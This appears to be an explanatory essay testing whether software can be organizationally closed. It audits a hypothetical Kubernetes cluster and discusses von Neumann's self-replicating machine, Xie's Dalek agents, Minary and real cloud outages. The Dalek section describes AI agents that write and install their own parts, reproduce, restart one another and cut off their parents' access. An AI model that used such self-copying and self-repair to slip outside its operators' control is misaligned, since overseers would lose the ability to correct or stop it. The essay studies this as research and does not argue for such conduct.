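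Wilson and Prescott have written a computer model of constraint closure. It has 20 variables that must all reach 1. A slow process fixes some of them and leaves the rest open. A fast process then tries random values for the open ones, up to 1,000 times, before the slow process moves again. The slow process usually rejects a change that would lengthen the search, so each process constrains the other. In one run the model first reached its target on the 884th slow step and then reached it more and more quickly. But neither process makes the code that runs the other, and neither could restore the other if it were deleted. The model shows that a computer can represent mutual constraint, which Rubin and colleagues already accept.

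An algorithm is also different from a machine that runs one. A cluster has disks that wear out and memory that loses its contents, and its code describes neither. A physical system that runs algorithms might therefore be closed even if no algorithm could be. Rubin and colleagues' objection to AI systems, that their loops do not regenerate the constraints behind them, is more relevant. One can check whether it applies to a particular cluster by listing the cluster's parts and finding out what replaces each one.

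### Auditing a three-node cluster

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, define an autonomous system as one that regenerates, from within, the constraints that make it up. They warn that a diagram only identifies candidates for these roles. Testing the candidates takes evidence about materials, timing and the effects of interfering with the system.

The following audit is a worked example using a hypothetical cluster of three physical machines, each of which runs a copy of the control plane and some application Pods. An administrator set up the cluster with kubeadm, so the kubelets start the control plane from static files. An outside company runs the image registry, the store from which a kubelet downloads any image it lacks. The audit counts copies of the same thing as one constraint.

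| Constraint | How the cluster loses it | What restores it | Is that on the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application Pod | Its program crashes or its machine fails | The controller manager orders a new one and a kubelet starts it | Yes |
| Controller manager | It crashes | The kubelet | Yes |
| API server | It crashes | The kubelet | Yes |
| etcd data | A disk fails | The other copies, once an administrator adds a new member | Partly |
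| Kubelet | It crashes | The operating system, if the kubelet's certificate is valid | Yes |
| Operating system | It crashes, or its files become corrupted | The hardware reloads it after a crash, and an administrator reinstalls damaged files | Partly |
| Image registry | Its servers or disks fail | The company that runs it | No |
| Credentials | They expire | The controller manager signs new ones for the kubelets, and an administrator renews most of the others | Partly |
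| Hardware | It wears out | A manufacturer and a technician | No |
| Power | The supply fails | The electricity company | No |

Most of the credentials are certificates, files that prove a program's identity to the other components, and by default they last a year. Well before its certificate expires, each kubelet requests a new one through the API server, and the controller manager signs it. In a kubeadm cluster, a kubelet that restarts with an expired certificate normally exits at once, so it can't start any Pods, including those of the control plane.

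With an arrow meaning "helps to restore", the main part of the graph is

hardware → operating system → kubelet

kubelet → API server, controller manager → kubelet certificate → kubelet

kubelet, controller manager → application Pod

Finding a closed set means removing everything that lacks an arrow in or an arrow out. The application Pod goes first because it restores nothing. The registry, the hardware and the power go too because nothing on the list restores them, and the operating system follows once the hardware is gone. The etcd data also goes because its only incoming arrow is from itself, and closure requires one from another member.

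That leaves the kubelet, the API server, the controller manager and the kubelet certificate. Each of the four depends on another and supports another. Every loop among them passes through the kubelet, so they do not contain two separate closed sets. If starting a program counts as producing it, these four are strictly closed and the other six constraints stay outside. The earlier graph of an ordinary cluster contained no such loop because it showed only restarts. Montévil and Mossio recommend ascribing closure only to the largest closed set in the available description. Ten constraints are far from a full description of a cluster, so a longer list might add to the four.

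The etcd data would form a second loop if each of its three copies counted separately, since any two can restore the third. Kauffman and Roli treat double-stranded RNA, in which each strand is the template for the other, as a similar self-producing set. But in this cluster an administrator has to add the replacement member, and the etcd program and the disks do the copying.

The larger loop looks weaker when one asks what each arrow produces. The controller manager's signature creates a certificate that did not exist before. The other three members start again from stored code. Three increasingly severe tests on the controller manager show how much depends on that code:

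1. Someone stops all its running copies. The kubelets start new ones within seconds.
2. Someone also deletes its image from one machine. The kubelet there downloads the image again from the registry.
3. Someone deletes the image from all three machines and from the registry. Nothing in the cluster can write it again.

The third test is stricter than it looks, because a cell that lost every copy of an essential gene could not recreate it either. The second test is fairer, because a cell can copy its genes with machinery it made, while the cluster gets its replacement image from an outside company. If the arrows had to start from whatever supplies a program's code, the arrows from the kubelet to the API server and the controller manager would disappear, leaving no closed set.

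The certificates for the cluster's control plane last a year by default, and an administrator normally renews them, often as part of an upgrade. If nobody does, they expire, the API server and the controller manager can no longer work together, and the kubelets can't renew their certificates. So even when nothing breaks, the loop lasts only about a year without human help.

### Telling supplies from constraints

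Cells also depend on things they don't make, such as sugar and oxygen, and closure theorists still count them as closed. If everything a cluster gets from outside were allowed on the same grounds, the audit would show very little. The argument therefore needs a rule that separates supplies, which a closed system may import, from constraints, which it has to make if they are to count as part of it.

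Montévil and Mossio's definition already contains such a rule. A process uses up its supplies and leaves its constraints unchanged. The same thing can be a supply in one process and a constraint in another, as they show with ATP, the molecule that carries energy around a cell. A reaction that takes energy from ATP uses it up, so ATP is a supply for that reaction. But ATP also carries energy from the breakdown of sugar to the reaction that needs it. That transfer as a whole leaves the ATP unchanged, so ATP is a constraint for the transfer.

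By this rule, electricity is a supply, because the machines use it and turn it into heat. Removing it from the list leaves nine constraints, five of them outside the loop. The image, the operating system and the processor stay on the list because a restart does not use them up. The time scale that matters is that of the restart, and the processor does not change in the seconds a restart takes, even if a cluster goes through machines over ten years much as an animal goes through food.

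A closed system may also rely on some outside constraints, as the cell relied on its flask, and some theorists allow a good deal of this. In Kauffman and Roli's definition of a self-producing chemical set, some of the catalysts may arrive with the food. They also regard a virus inside a cell as a whole whose parts exist for and by means of one another, although the infected cell has the machinery for making proteins. According to Rubin and colleagues, the first computer model of autopoiesis also got its essential catalysts from outside.

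These examples help to answer the objection that the cluster relies on an outside registry and bought processors. But they cannot show that the cluster is closed, because some of its constraints must still come from inside. Otherwise any machine that received regular deliveries would qualify. The only candidates for internal constraints in the audit are the four members of the certificate loop, and three of them depend on restarts.

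### Running programs do decay

A better defence of those restarts begins with the difference between an image and a running program. Only a running scheduler, not its image on a disk, can assign a Pod to a node. The running scheduler exists as a pattern of electric charges, much of it in memory chips that have to rewrite their contents many times a second because the charges leak away. The operating system clears this pattern after a crash, and a power cut destroys it, so a restart has to build a new one.

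This is enough to meet Montévil and Mossio's definition of dependence, because a scheduler has to be running to do its work, and after a crash it stays down unless something restarts it.

Restarting a crashed program closely parallels replacing an enzyme. When an enzyme breaks down, the gene for it normally survives, and ribosomes build a new enzyme from a copy of the same instructions. Montévil and Mossio count this as production. If a restart produced nothing because the instructions had survived, then replacing an enzyme would produce nothing either. The starter-motor comparison is misleading because a stalled engine keeps its working parts, whereas a crashed program has lost the physical pattern that performed its function.

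Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Life as Plasmas*, give a reason to doubt that this decay matters. They study dusty plasma, an electrically charged gas containing small grains that can arrange themselves into spirals. The spirals fall apart as soon as the flow of charged particles stops, but one can pause a computer simulation of them indefinitely. Hinrichs and colleagues conclude that the plasma has something at stake that the simulation lacks.

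A paused program, however, still needs physical upkeep. It survives either in memory that still has power or as a record on disk. Hinrichs and colleagues propose a measure that distinguishes these two cases, although they don't apply it to both. It compares how fast a system loses information with and without energy driving it. A hard drive scores about zero because it keeps its data without power, while working memory should score well above zero because it loses its data.

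The measure is not yet reliable enough to settle the question. When Hinrichs and colleagues compared models of an externally driven pattern and a self-maintaining one, they expected the self-maintaining pattern to score higher, but it scored −0.69 and the driven pattern scored +0.69. They attribute this result to their choice of which property of the patterns to observe, and do not claim to have measured a difference in closure.

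Programs that start one another would fit another definition of closure even better. *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024) looks for closure among processes, because constraints also change over other time scales, just as processes do. Each process must be generated by another and help to generate another. But candles, tornadoes and the water cycle can also meet this definition, as the paper acknowledges, so meeting it would be weak evidence that a cluster resembles a cell.

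On the stricter definition, the parallel with enzymes is a good answer to the claim that restarts produce nothing, but it doesn't address a narrower objection about what a restart relies on. A cell's enzymes help copy and repair its genes, and the cell makes its own ribosomes. Kauffman and Roli imagine replacing every gene in a cell with a random sequence, and expect that the cell would almost certainly die.

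Suppose someone replaced the image of a cluster's controller manager with an unrelated program. The kubelets would start the new program just as readily. Nothing would sign their new certificates, so within a year the old ones would expire, and any kubelet that then restarted would fail. To that extent the cluster does depend on what its stored programs do. But the image, the operating system and the processors would be unharmed, because the controller manager never maintained them.

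## The argument that a designed system can close on itself

An engineer could try to bring the stored programs inside the repair loop by building a system that contains the full code for its own repair parts, which in turn maintain and copy that code. The plan for such a machine is almost eighty years old. The system would do more than restart what someone else had produced. If closure depends on what a system does now rather than on its origin, it would not matter that a person designed it.

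### One description, two uses

The plan comes from a 1948 lecture by the mathematician John von Neumann, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. A machine that builds copies of itself seems to need a complete description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided the regress by using one description in two ways.

His machine has four working parts and a description:

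- The constructor, A, reads a description and builds whatever it describes.
- The copier, B, duplicates a description without interpreting it.
- The controller, C, tells A and B when to act. It has nothing to do with Kubernetes controllers, so from here on it is the "sequencer".
- The payload, D, is any other machinery the machine happens to carry. Construction and copying don't use it.
- The description, G, covers A, B, C and D but not itself.

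The whole machine is E = (A + B + C + D) + G, and one cycle goes like this:

1. C sets A to work on G, and A builds a new A + B + C + D. The new body has no description yet.
2. C sets B to work on G, and B's copy goes into the new body.
3. C detaches the new machine and starts it.

The result is another E. The description does not have to include a description of itself, because B copies it as a plain object. The method works only if G stays unchanged during copying and the surroundings supply parts and energy.

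Any change to G alters the next machine's body, and B passes the change on to later generations. According to the university lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, von Neumann considered self-replication trivial, since crystals do it, and wanted to find the least complexity that a machine needs in order to evolve. His constructor is therefore "universal", able to build anything a description can specify. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes a warning that a universal constructor cannot necessarily build itself, and that self-replication requires much less than universality.

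One can draw von Neumann's machine as a repair graph, although he was not writing about organizational closure. The constructor makes the next copier and sequencer, the copier makes the next description, and the next constructor depends on the description and the sequencer. If successive copies count as the same constraint, each of the four parts depends on another and supports another, which is enough for overall closure. But the plan produces new machines and has no step for repairing an old one, so nothing in the cycle replaces a copier that breaks.

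### A machine made of text

Xie (2026), in *Dalek*, adapts the plan to AI agents and adds repair. According to Xie, an agent can already write itself new tools, but loaders, image builders and deployment scripts outside the agent determine whether a tool survives a restart or is included in a copy of the agent. Dalek moves those jobs inside the machine.

Its parts are small programs that exchange text messages. They belong to groups called channels, and each channel has a ledger, a file that records every message and every part installed or removed. New entries go at the end, and no part can change the old ones through the system of messages. A complete Dalek machine starts with three channels:

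- The construction channel contains the constructor, the copier and the sequencer.
- The registry keeps the description, which contains the source text of every part in all three channels, including the registry's own.
- The author channel contains a program that calls a language model and a tester that tries out the model's code. It takes the place of von Neumann's payload.

The description also contains the runtime, the program that delivers messages and writes the ledgers.

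Much of this resembles Kubernetes. The description is a desired state, the ledgers show which parts are installed, and the constructor can reconcile the two. But a Kubernetes record names an image stored elsewhere, while Dalek's description contains the programs themselves, including the constructor.

One experiment shows how the list grows. Xie asked a new machine with no file-handling part to write "hello" into a file and read it back. The language model wrote the missing part. The tester rejected two versions and passed the third, the constructor installed it, and the registry added it to the description. The model then used the new part to finish the task. The process took about 90 seconds. When the machine later reproduced, its offspring had an identical file-handling part but not the file. In an earlier run, the model had written a part with the task built into it and never used it.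 Xie got the better result by changing the author program's instructions.

Reproduction follows von Neumann's cycle, except that the parent builds only the offspring's construction channel. The parent then sends it the description and a start message, and loses direct access. Xie calls this moment "closure", because afterwards only the offspring's own constructor can change its structure. That constructor builds everything else. Closure in this sense restricts access, and a machine could have it without being organizationally closed. Xie does not measure Dalek against Montévil and Mossio's definition, so the comparison below with closure of constraints is this report's application of their theory.

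### What the host must supply

Claims that software maintains itself often leave it unclear where the software ends. Xie deals with this through a host contract, a short list of what the machine may take from outside. Every mechanism that affects a claim about the machine has to be either part of the machine or on the list, which has three items:

- Execution means loading source code and starting it as an independent software process. The independence matters because an offspring must be able to outlive its parent.
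- Storage means reading and writing files, including adding a line to a file in one indivisible step. The ledgers depend on this.
- Network means sending and receiving data.

In the experiments, Linux, Python 3 and a file system supplied all three, with files serving as inboxes. The list does not include a clock. A Dalek machine does nothing until a message arrives, so to act regularly it needs ticks sent from outside.

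By Xie's own rule, if a system leaves construction to a service on the host, the ability to construct belongs to the host, not the system. An ordinary Kubernetes cluster lacks this ability because its images come from elsewhere, while Dalek has it for its own programs.

Even a short contract can cover a lot of machinery. "Execution" includes a processor, an operating system and a Python interpreter. A restart uses up none of these, so they are constraints that Dalek relies on but does not make. The description contains the program that calls the language model, but Dalek reaches the model itself, one of DeepSeek's in these experiments, over the network and can't rebuild it. The contract also covers only changes to the machine's organization, so a part can read or alter a file directly without leaving a trace in a ledger.

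### Three repairs

The evidence for Dalek's repairs comes from one single-author preprint, published with the ledgers of its live-model runs. The ledgers are good evidence of which events led to which, because the runtime writes them and the language model can't sign a message as another part. Xie ran each live-model experiment only once, so the ledgers can't show how often a repair would succeed, and Xie claims only that the repair path exists.

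The simplest repair used a scripted stand-in for the model. Xie took a minimal machine, which has only the construction channel and the registry, and added a channel with a program that echoed messages back. Xie then stopped the machine, deleted the new channel's ledger and restarted the machine. The runtime finds channels by reading their ledgers, so the added channel no longer existed. On start-up, the constructor compared the description with what was there, skipped the intact channels and rebuilt the missing one with the same program and connections. The new ledger was empty, so the channel's history was permanently lost.

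This is competent reconciliation, but it isn't evidence of closure. An echo program repairs nothing, so anyone looking for a closed set would exclude it first, just as they would an application Pod.

The next experiment used a live model and three machines. Xie described two parts, a hub that keeps a list of machines and a reporter that contacts the others at every tick and restarts any that have disappeared. The model in the first machine wrote both parts in about eight minutes, and two offspring inherited them. All three machines were exchanging messages within six seconds of the first offspring's birth, and Xie then killed the parent.

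The first offspring detected the loss but didn't restart its parent, no matter how many ticks Xie sent. The model had written the restart request as two pieces of text, but the runtime accepts it only as one, so it discarded the request without an error message. Xie found the mistake and sent a diagnosis, with the old code and the location of the fault, to the offspring's author channel. About 70 seconds later, the model had written a corrected reporter and the constructor had installed it. At the next tick, the offspring restarted its parent, which rebuilt itself from its own ledgers and responded.

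Three machines that can all restart one another would form a larger version of the loop between heart and the Erlang runtime. Xie's experiment shows a restart in only one direction. The faulty reporter came from the parent, and Xie reports correcting it only in the offspring that carried out the rescue. With its old reporter, the parent could not have restarted that offspring in return. A stopped Dalek machine needs another machine to restart it because, as Xie acknowledges, it cannot wake itself.

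The third repair bears most directly on closure, because the missing part belonged to the repair and copying machinery. Xie had the constructor remove the sequencer, which also deleted it from the description. A request for an offspring then had no effect. Xie sent the author channel a 1,451-character specification of how a sequencer should respond to messages, with none of the old code. The model wrote a new sequencer, the tester passed it on the first attempt, and the constructor installed the 2,112-character program. With it, the machine produced an offspring, which used its inherited copy to produce a third generation. The run took four minutes.

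In the hypothetical three-node cluster, nothing could write the controller manager's image again once someone had deleted every copy. Dalek recovered from a similar loss. The old sequencer's text survived in the construction channel's ledger, but Dalek has no message that would let the author fetch it. The new sequencer also had a different structure and handled a case the original had missed, which suggests that the model wrote it afresh. The ledgers can't prove this because they don't record direct file access, and Xie presents it as a conclusion from behaviour.

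Xie removed the sequencer, noticed what was missing and specified what would count as a replacement. The machine did not detect the loss. Xie acknowledges this and describes all of Dalek's abilities as mechanisms whose targets and diagnoses come from outside. The objection about external standards therefore applies to Dalek as much as to Kubernetes.

### Two failures with no way back

Each channel has a receptionist, the part that receives its incoming messages. In the construction channel, this is the constructor. If it fails and no successor is ready, nothing can receive requests to install parts, including a request to install a new constructor. The runtime blocks attempts to remove a current receptionist, but it can't guarantee that the program in that position works.

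This weakness does not by itself rule out closure, because cells have it too. Ribosomes contain proteins that only ribosomes can make, so a cell that lost all its ribosomes at once could not make more. Cells survive by having thousands and replacing them while others still work. Dalek has one constructor, which can install its successor only while it is still running. This leaves Dalek with a much thinner margin than a cell, but the difference is one of number, not kind.

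The other fatal case begins with a message that crashes the runtime, perhaps by using up the computer's memory. Because the message is already in the ledger and not marked as finished, the runtime delivers it again after a restart and crashes again. A neighbour cannot help, because it can only restart the machine, which leads to the same crash. An Erlang supervisor's restart limit would at least end the cycle. Xie leaves isolating such messages to future engineering.

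In both cases the description survives in the machine's relatives, which can build another machine from it. But Xie defines an individual by both its description and its history, so the new machine would be a different individual because it would start with empty ledgers.

### Where the loop runs

Xie's definition of an individual matters for closure, because the best-supported loop in Dalek passes from one machine to the next:

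constructor → sequencer → offspring's constructor

The constructor installed the new sequencer, which then directed the birth in which the offspring received its own constructor. That constructor built the rest of the offspring's body and helped to produce the third generation. The runtime can also be changed through this loop. In a scripted test, Xie installed a sequencer that edited the runtime's text in the description so that the runtime would mark every ledger entry. The parent's entries stayed unmarked, but every entry in the next two generations had the mark.

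Montévil and Mossio's definition allows for replacement, and a new Erlang runtime starts a heart program that replaces a dead one. A Dalek's offspring, however, runs alongside its parent and replaces nothing in it. If the sequencer only makes constructors for other machines, it does not maintain the constructor it works with, which suggests that the lineage is closed rather than the individual machine.

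The design allows a closed loop inside one machine. The model could write a successor to the constructor, and the constructor could install a successor to the author program, including its instructions and its link to the model. Together, these steps would make a closed pair. Xie tested neither step. The closest test replaced the faulty reporter, which was the receptionist of its own channel, while the machine was running. A convincing demonstration would make a single machine replace its constructor and its author program in turn, preferably after real faults.

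Such a machine would have a better claim to organizational closure than a self-hosted Kubernetes control plane, whose members restart only from images built elsewhere. The claim would cover Dalek's organization as text, but not anything that runs the text.

### Two other claims of self-making software

Attempts to bring biological self-production into computing predate Dalek. *Towards Autopoietic Computing* (Briscoe and Dini, 2010) reviews earlier work without building a system. It reports an argument, due mainly to Letelier and colleagues, that no Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can simulate an autopoietic system. According to this argument, a system that keeps remaking itself creates new states without limit, whereas a computable procedure must be finite.

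This reasoning does not work as stated. A Turing machine has a finite list of instructions but an unlimited tape, so a simple counting program passes through an unlimited number of states. Briscoe and Dini mention an explicitly computable model of self-generating systems and concede that many, if not most, of the claims they discuss remain unproven.

Briscoe and Dini's account of an early simulation is more useful. In 1974 Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published a computer model in which simulated molecules appeared to build and maintain their own enclosing membrane. When later researchers rebuilt the program, they found that it had relied on an undocumented rule preventing certain molecules from bonding. The closure therefore came partly from the programmers' rule, not from the simulated reactions alone. Briscoe and Dini, following Letelier and colleagues, take this as a sign that autopoiesis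 is not computable, but a fault in one program is poor evidence that no program could compute it.

This is a good reason to check where the work happens in any system that seems to make itself. Xie's test is to rename every part and channel in a Dalek description and adjust the code to match, after which the runtime should behave exactly as before. A runtime with a special rule for the construction channel would fail, because that hidden rule would be doing the constructor's work.

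The other, much bolder claim comes from Connor and Defant (2026), who present what they call a candidate for the first formally provable autopoietic building block in *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis*. In Minary, several evaluators respond to the same signals, and the system stores a running correction for each evaluator, based on how far its response differs from the group's average. The central mathematical result is that the signal cancels out of the corrections.

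Suppose two evaluators have fixed competence scores of 0.9 and 0.5, no corrections yet, and a response equal to the signal minus the score.

| Signal | Responses | Average | Average minus each response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.2 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 and −0.2 |
| 0.3 | −0.6 and −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 and −0.2 |

The signal changes the responses and the average but not the corrections. Connor and Defant prove that the stored corrections settle into a stable statistical pattern. They argue that these corrections must come from the system's own dynamics because they don't come from the input, and that the system therefore produces itself.

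The proof is about stability, and the argument's last step doesn't follow from it. A clock's hands also move regardless of what is happening in the room, but they don't make the clock. In Minary, the evaluators and the updating code help produce the stored corrections, but the corrections don't rebuild the evaluators or the code. If we remove everything the system never rebuilds, only the corrections remain, with an arrow back to themselves, and a candle flame has the same graph.

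Connor and Defant anticipate part of this objection. They reply that a computer's components are its states, and that demanding more would rule out computational autopoiesis by definition, since "no running process produces its own substrate". They are right about hardware but too pessimistic about code, because Dalek installed a newly written program as one of its own working parts. A strict definition also would not be bad merely because no software met it. Connor's company, Autopoetic, supported the work, and Minary is patent-pending, so there is a commercial interest in the looser standard.

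### Whether cells have instructions

Kauffman and Roli argue that von Neumann's plan does not describe living things. His constructor can build anything, so it needs separate instructions to build something in particular. The instructions are used in one step and copied in another, and Kauffman and Roli see those two roles as the distinction between software and hardware. They argue that a cell builds only itself. Ashkenasy's set of nine peptides reproduces without any separate part that serves as instructions. If they are right, carrying out von Neumann's plan perfectly would bring Dalek no closer to being a cell.

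Kauffman and Roli also discuss a counterexample from the physicist Paul Davies. Genes and the machinery that reads them can together make any protein that a gene can encode, which closely resembles a universal constructor with a description. Kauffman and Roli answer that the machinery may be universal but the whole cell is not, so they expect random genes to kill the cell.

That is a large concession. Modern cells use their DNA in both of von Neumann's ways, since one set of enzymes reads it to make proteins and another copies it before the cell divides. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner, who credited von Neumann with showing that the description is separate from the constructor. Brenner thought the physicist Erwin Schrödinger was wrong in 1944 to treat chromosomes as both the plan and the builder. Cells do build only themselves, but that specificity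 comes largely from what their genes describe.

The peptide set shows that closure can exist without instructions, but this does not mean that instructions prevent closure. Montévil and Mossio's three conditions do not exclude descriptions. A description is a constraint if it shapes construction without changing, and it belongs to the closed set if the system also maintains it.

The random-gene thought experiment is more damaging when applied to Dalek. Replacing every program in a machine's description with random text would leave the machine running much as before, because it restarts from its ledgers and uses the description only to rebuild missing channels or to reproduce. Its offspring would receive a nonsense constructor and never develop. A cell, by contrast, constantly reads its genes to replace the enzymes it is losing, so randomizing them would soon kill the cell itself.

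## The view that closure comes in degrees or includes the human operators

The arguments so far depend on the assumptions that a system is either closed or not, and that the people who run it are outside it. If closure instead comes in degrees, or is only a way of modelling things, a cluster might be partly closed on its own. If the people count as parts, the cluster might belong to a closed system without being one. These positions are easy to confuse because both allow for software that needs human help, but they have different implications for whether the software itself is closed.

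### Gas leaks and panic attacks

The philosopher Justin Garson objects that organizational theories attribute functions to far too many things. Garson works with a simplified version, in which a part has a function if what it does helps keep that part in existence. Suppose gas leaks into a laboratory and knocks out every scientist who comes to seal the leak. The leak persists because it knocks out the scientists, but nobody would call that its function. Panic disorder is similar, since each attack leaves a person more nervous and so more likely to have another.

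Closure theorists have answers to both cases. The leak doesn't make or repair the pipe it comes from. Mossio and Moreno make the same point with a frictionless billiard table, where the balls could bounce forever but their bouncing would produce neither the balls nor the table. Panic disorder occurs in a person whose whole body is closed, and the theory assigns functions by what helps to maintain that body. By that standard, a nervous system that triggers panic when there is no danger is malfunctioning, however well the disorder sustains itself.

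Another reply treats closure of constraints as a general model, not a definition. This avoids a dispute in which critics can always look for new counterexamples and theorists can always add conditions to exclude them. The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that a model cannot maximize generality, realism and precision at once, so modellers have to give up some of one to get the other two. On this reading, closure theorists give up precision. They describe a pattern that many living things share, and researchers add the details when they apply the model.

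Soto, Montévil and colleagues have used it this way to study breast tissue grown in three-dimensional culture. Their model has five interacting layers of constraints, and its cells can push on their neighbours, divide, move at random or die. Researchers can add or remove a constraint and see what changes. If the model helps them understand tumours, a strange case involving a gas leak is no reason to abandon it.

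For a cluster, this would mean judging a repair graph by whether it is useful. Engineers could use such a graph to see that a self-hosted control plane won't survive a reboot, or that a repair loop will stop when its certificates expire. But the graph can be useful even if the cluster isn't closed, just as a fluid model of traffic can be useful even though traffic isn't a fluid. Closure theorists also claim to describe how organisms really work, so applying their concept to a cluster still requires checking whether the graph matches the actual causal relations in the cluster.

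### How much closure?

Montévil and Mossio suggest that a system can have a "tendency to closure" without being fully closed. Ecologists have applied this idea to the small ecosystem inside a bromeliad, a tropical plant. Its organisms depend heavily on one another but also on things outside the plant. Using the looser notion, ecologists can say that each kind of organism has a function there.

A cluster could have a tendency to closure too, but it is hard to say how much. One crude measure is the share of its constraints that belong to a closed set. In the earlier audit of a three-node cluster, the share was four out of ten, or 40 per cent, if restarting a program counts as producing it. Listing the hardware separately as processors, memory, disks and network cards would make it four out of 13, or 31 per cent, without changing anything in the cluster. The measure could still compare two versions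 of one cluster if both used the same list, but it could not show that a cluster is 40 per cent as closed as a cell.

### Closure among processes

A more exact way to loosen the definition is to look for closure among processes instead of constraints. *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* draws an arrow from one process to another if

1. the second would not be happening in that system if the first had not happened; and
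2. the two physically interact for some period.

As before, a closed graph needs an arrow into and out of every member. An ordinary Kubernetes cluster seems to pass easily, although the paper does not discuss software:

reporting on Pods → ordering replacements → starting Pods → reporting on Pods

Under the stricter definition, this exchange counted only as feedback. It occurs even in a cluster that replaces only its customers' web servers, so closure of processes can't distinguish that cluster from one that repairs its own control plane.

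The paper calls a closed graph strictly closed if no smaller part of it is closed, and proves that the only such graphs are single rings. Every process in a closed graph has an arrow coming in, and there are finitely many processes, so a path traced backwards along the arrows must eventually revisit a process. Every closed graph therefore contains a ring, and if it contains anything else, the ring is a smaller closed part.

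This condition is more demanding than Montévil and Mossio's, which only forbids splitting the set into two closed sets. The four-member certificate loop in the audited cluster meets theirs but fails this one, because it contains a smaller ring:

kubelet → controller manager → kubelet certificate → kubelet

This ring leaves out the API server, which the cluster needs to renew the certificate. The ring still counts as closed because closure requires only that each member have at least one incoming arrow from inside the ring, even if the member also needs things outside it to work. The members of a closed graph may therefore be unable to keep going by themselves.

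Describing a system in less detail can also create loops that aren't really there. Suppose A helps produce B, and B helps produce C. Counting A and C as one thing puts arrows in both directions between it and B. To guard against this, the paper defines a kind of map between graphs, a homorheism, under which every loop in the detailed graph corresponds to one in the simplified graph, and vice versa.

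### A seven-day test

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, uses the word "closure" for a property that can be tested from outside the system. The scale rates an AI system on ten qualities, including planning, memory and tool use, and combines the scores into an index between 0 and 1. A system has "maintenance closure" if, without anyone patching it, it keeps a set share of its starting index for a set number of days while the web pages and software libraries around it change. The default is 80 per cent for seven days, or 14 days for robots.

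An agent that starts at 0.50 must therefore stay at or above 0.40. The index is a weighted geometric mean, so a zero on any quality that counts makes the whole index zero, but smaller losses have much less effect. Under the default weights for software agents, autonomy has a weight of 1 out of 10.25. If only the autonomy score fell, to a fraction x of its starting value, the index would fall to x^(1/10.25) of its own starting value, which stays above 0.8 until x is about 0.10. An agent could lose nearly nine-tenths of its autonomy score and still have maintenance closure, although a separate minimum of 0.6 for autonomy would stop it from qualifying for the level where the test first applies.

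The test measures how well performance lasts, which would be useful to know about any agent that works unattended, but it doesn't measure what maintains the agent. A program sturdy enough to run for a week without repairs could pass. The planned changes affect the agent's surroundings and don't destroy its working parts. The definition rules out human patches but doesn't mention the people who keep the agent's model and machines running. A week is also short, since a cluster's certificates last a year by default.

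The removal step in Chojecki's companion test, "expansion closure", would be more useful here. To pass, an agent must find and install a new kind of tool, improve its results with it, and lose the improvement when testers take the tool away. Testers could check for organizational closure in a similar way, by deleting a working part and seeing whether the other parts rebuild it.

Chojecki's paper is theoretical and reports no tests of real agents. In its one example of a system with maintenance closure, the system keeps 86 per cent of its index for seven days, but these numbers are invented.

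### Three outages that software could not repair

On the other view, the repair loop is closed only if it includes engineers, cloud providers and paying users. This is plausible only if the software depends on people for repair. Three company reports suggest that it does, although companies choose what to disclose.

The most detailed comes from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Its DynamoDB database relies on DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. A program called the DNS Planner writes plans for where to send traffic, and three independent copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, put them into effect. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), two of those copies interfered with each other on the night of 19 October:

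1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner went on producing plans, and another Enactor applied the newest.
3. The delayed Enactor, whose check was now out of date, overwrote the newest plan with its own old one.
4. The other Enactor's clean-up routine deleted the old plan because of its age.

But the old plan was now the one in use. Deleting it removed every address for DynamoDB's main entry point in the region and left every Enactor unable to apply another plan. The spare copies did not help because they all worked on the same damaged record. Engineers traced the problem to DNS after 50 minutes and had restored all the DNS information after two hours and 37 minutes.

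The return of DynamoDB then exposed a fault in EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines. EC2's management software needs a current lease on a physical server before it can start a new virtual machine there, and many leases had lapsed during the outage. The software tried to renew so many at once that the attempts timed out and added more attempts to the queue. Like Garson's gas leak, this backlog persisted because of its own effects, but it did not produce any of the servers it affected.

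AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. After several other attempts, its engineers limited incoming work and restarted selected management machines, which cleared the queues. They later had to turn off an automatic safety mechanism that was taking healthy capacity out of service. After the outage, AWS reported that it had disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and would fix the fault before turning them back on.

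OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) describes a fault that the company found quickly but could not reach quickly. On 11 December, the company installed a new monitoring service across hundreds of Kubernetes clusters. The service made every node send resource-intensive requests to the API servers, which overwhelmed the control plane in most of the large clusters. Programs in those clusters also needed the control plane to find one another, but stored addresses kept them working for a while and hid the problem as the installation spread.

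OpenAI's engineers identified the cause at 3:16 pm, just as customers began to notice. They needed to remove the monitoring service, but that required the control plane, which was too overloaded to respond. The controllers would not have removed the service themselves, because it was presumably part of the desired state. The engineers simultaneously made the clusters smaller, blocked network access to the administrative interface to stop new requests, and gave the API servers more resources. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 pm and the last at 7:38 pm. OpenAI then planned an emergency route into the control plane so that engineers could always reach it.

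Fifteen days later, OpenAI's own engineers couldn't complete the repair. A cloud provider's data centre lost power, which took down databases that several OpenAI products needed. Copies existed in other regions, but according to OpenAI's *High error rates for ChatGPT, APIs, and Sora* (2024), switching a whole region over to them required manual work by the provider. The provider moved some of the databases, but full recovery came only after it restored the region.

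These outages show that software depends on people for more than replacing worn-out machines. In the first two, the hardware was working and the trouble came from the software's own records, queues and instructions. The outages don't show how often software needs such help, since a fault that automation repairs rarely leads to a public report.

### Whether the people depend on the software

Closure requires dependence in both directions. Biologists and philosophers face a similar question about species that live in partnership. In *The Interactive Construction of Biological Individuality Through Biotic Entrenchment*, Hernández and Vecchi (2019) ask whether, when two organisms rely on each other, the closed system is one of them or the partnership.

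Some very common marine bacteria have lost the genes that protect them from hydrogen peroxide, which can kill them within hours when they live alone. They survive because other microbes remove it from the water, but nothing in the example suggests that those microbes need the bacteria in return.

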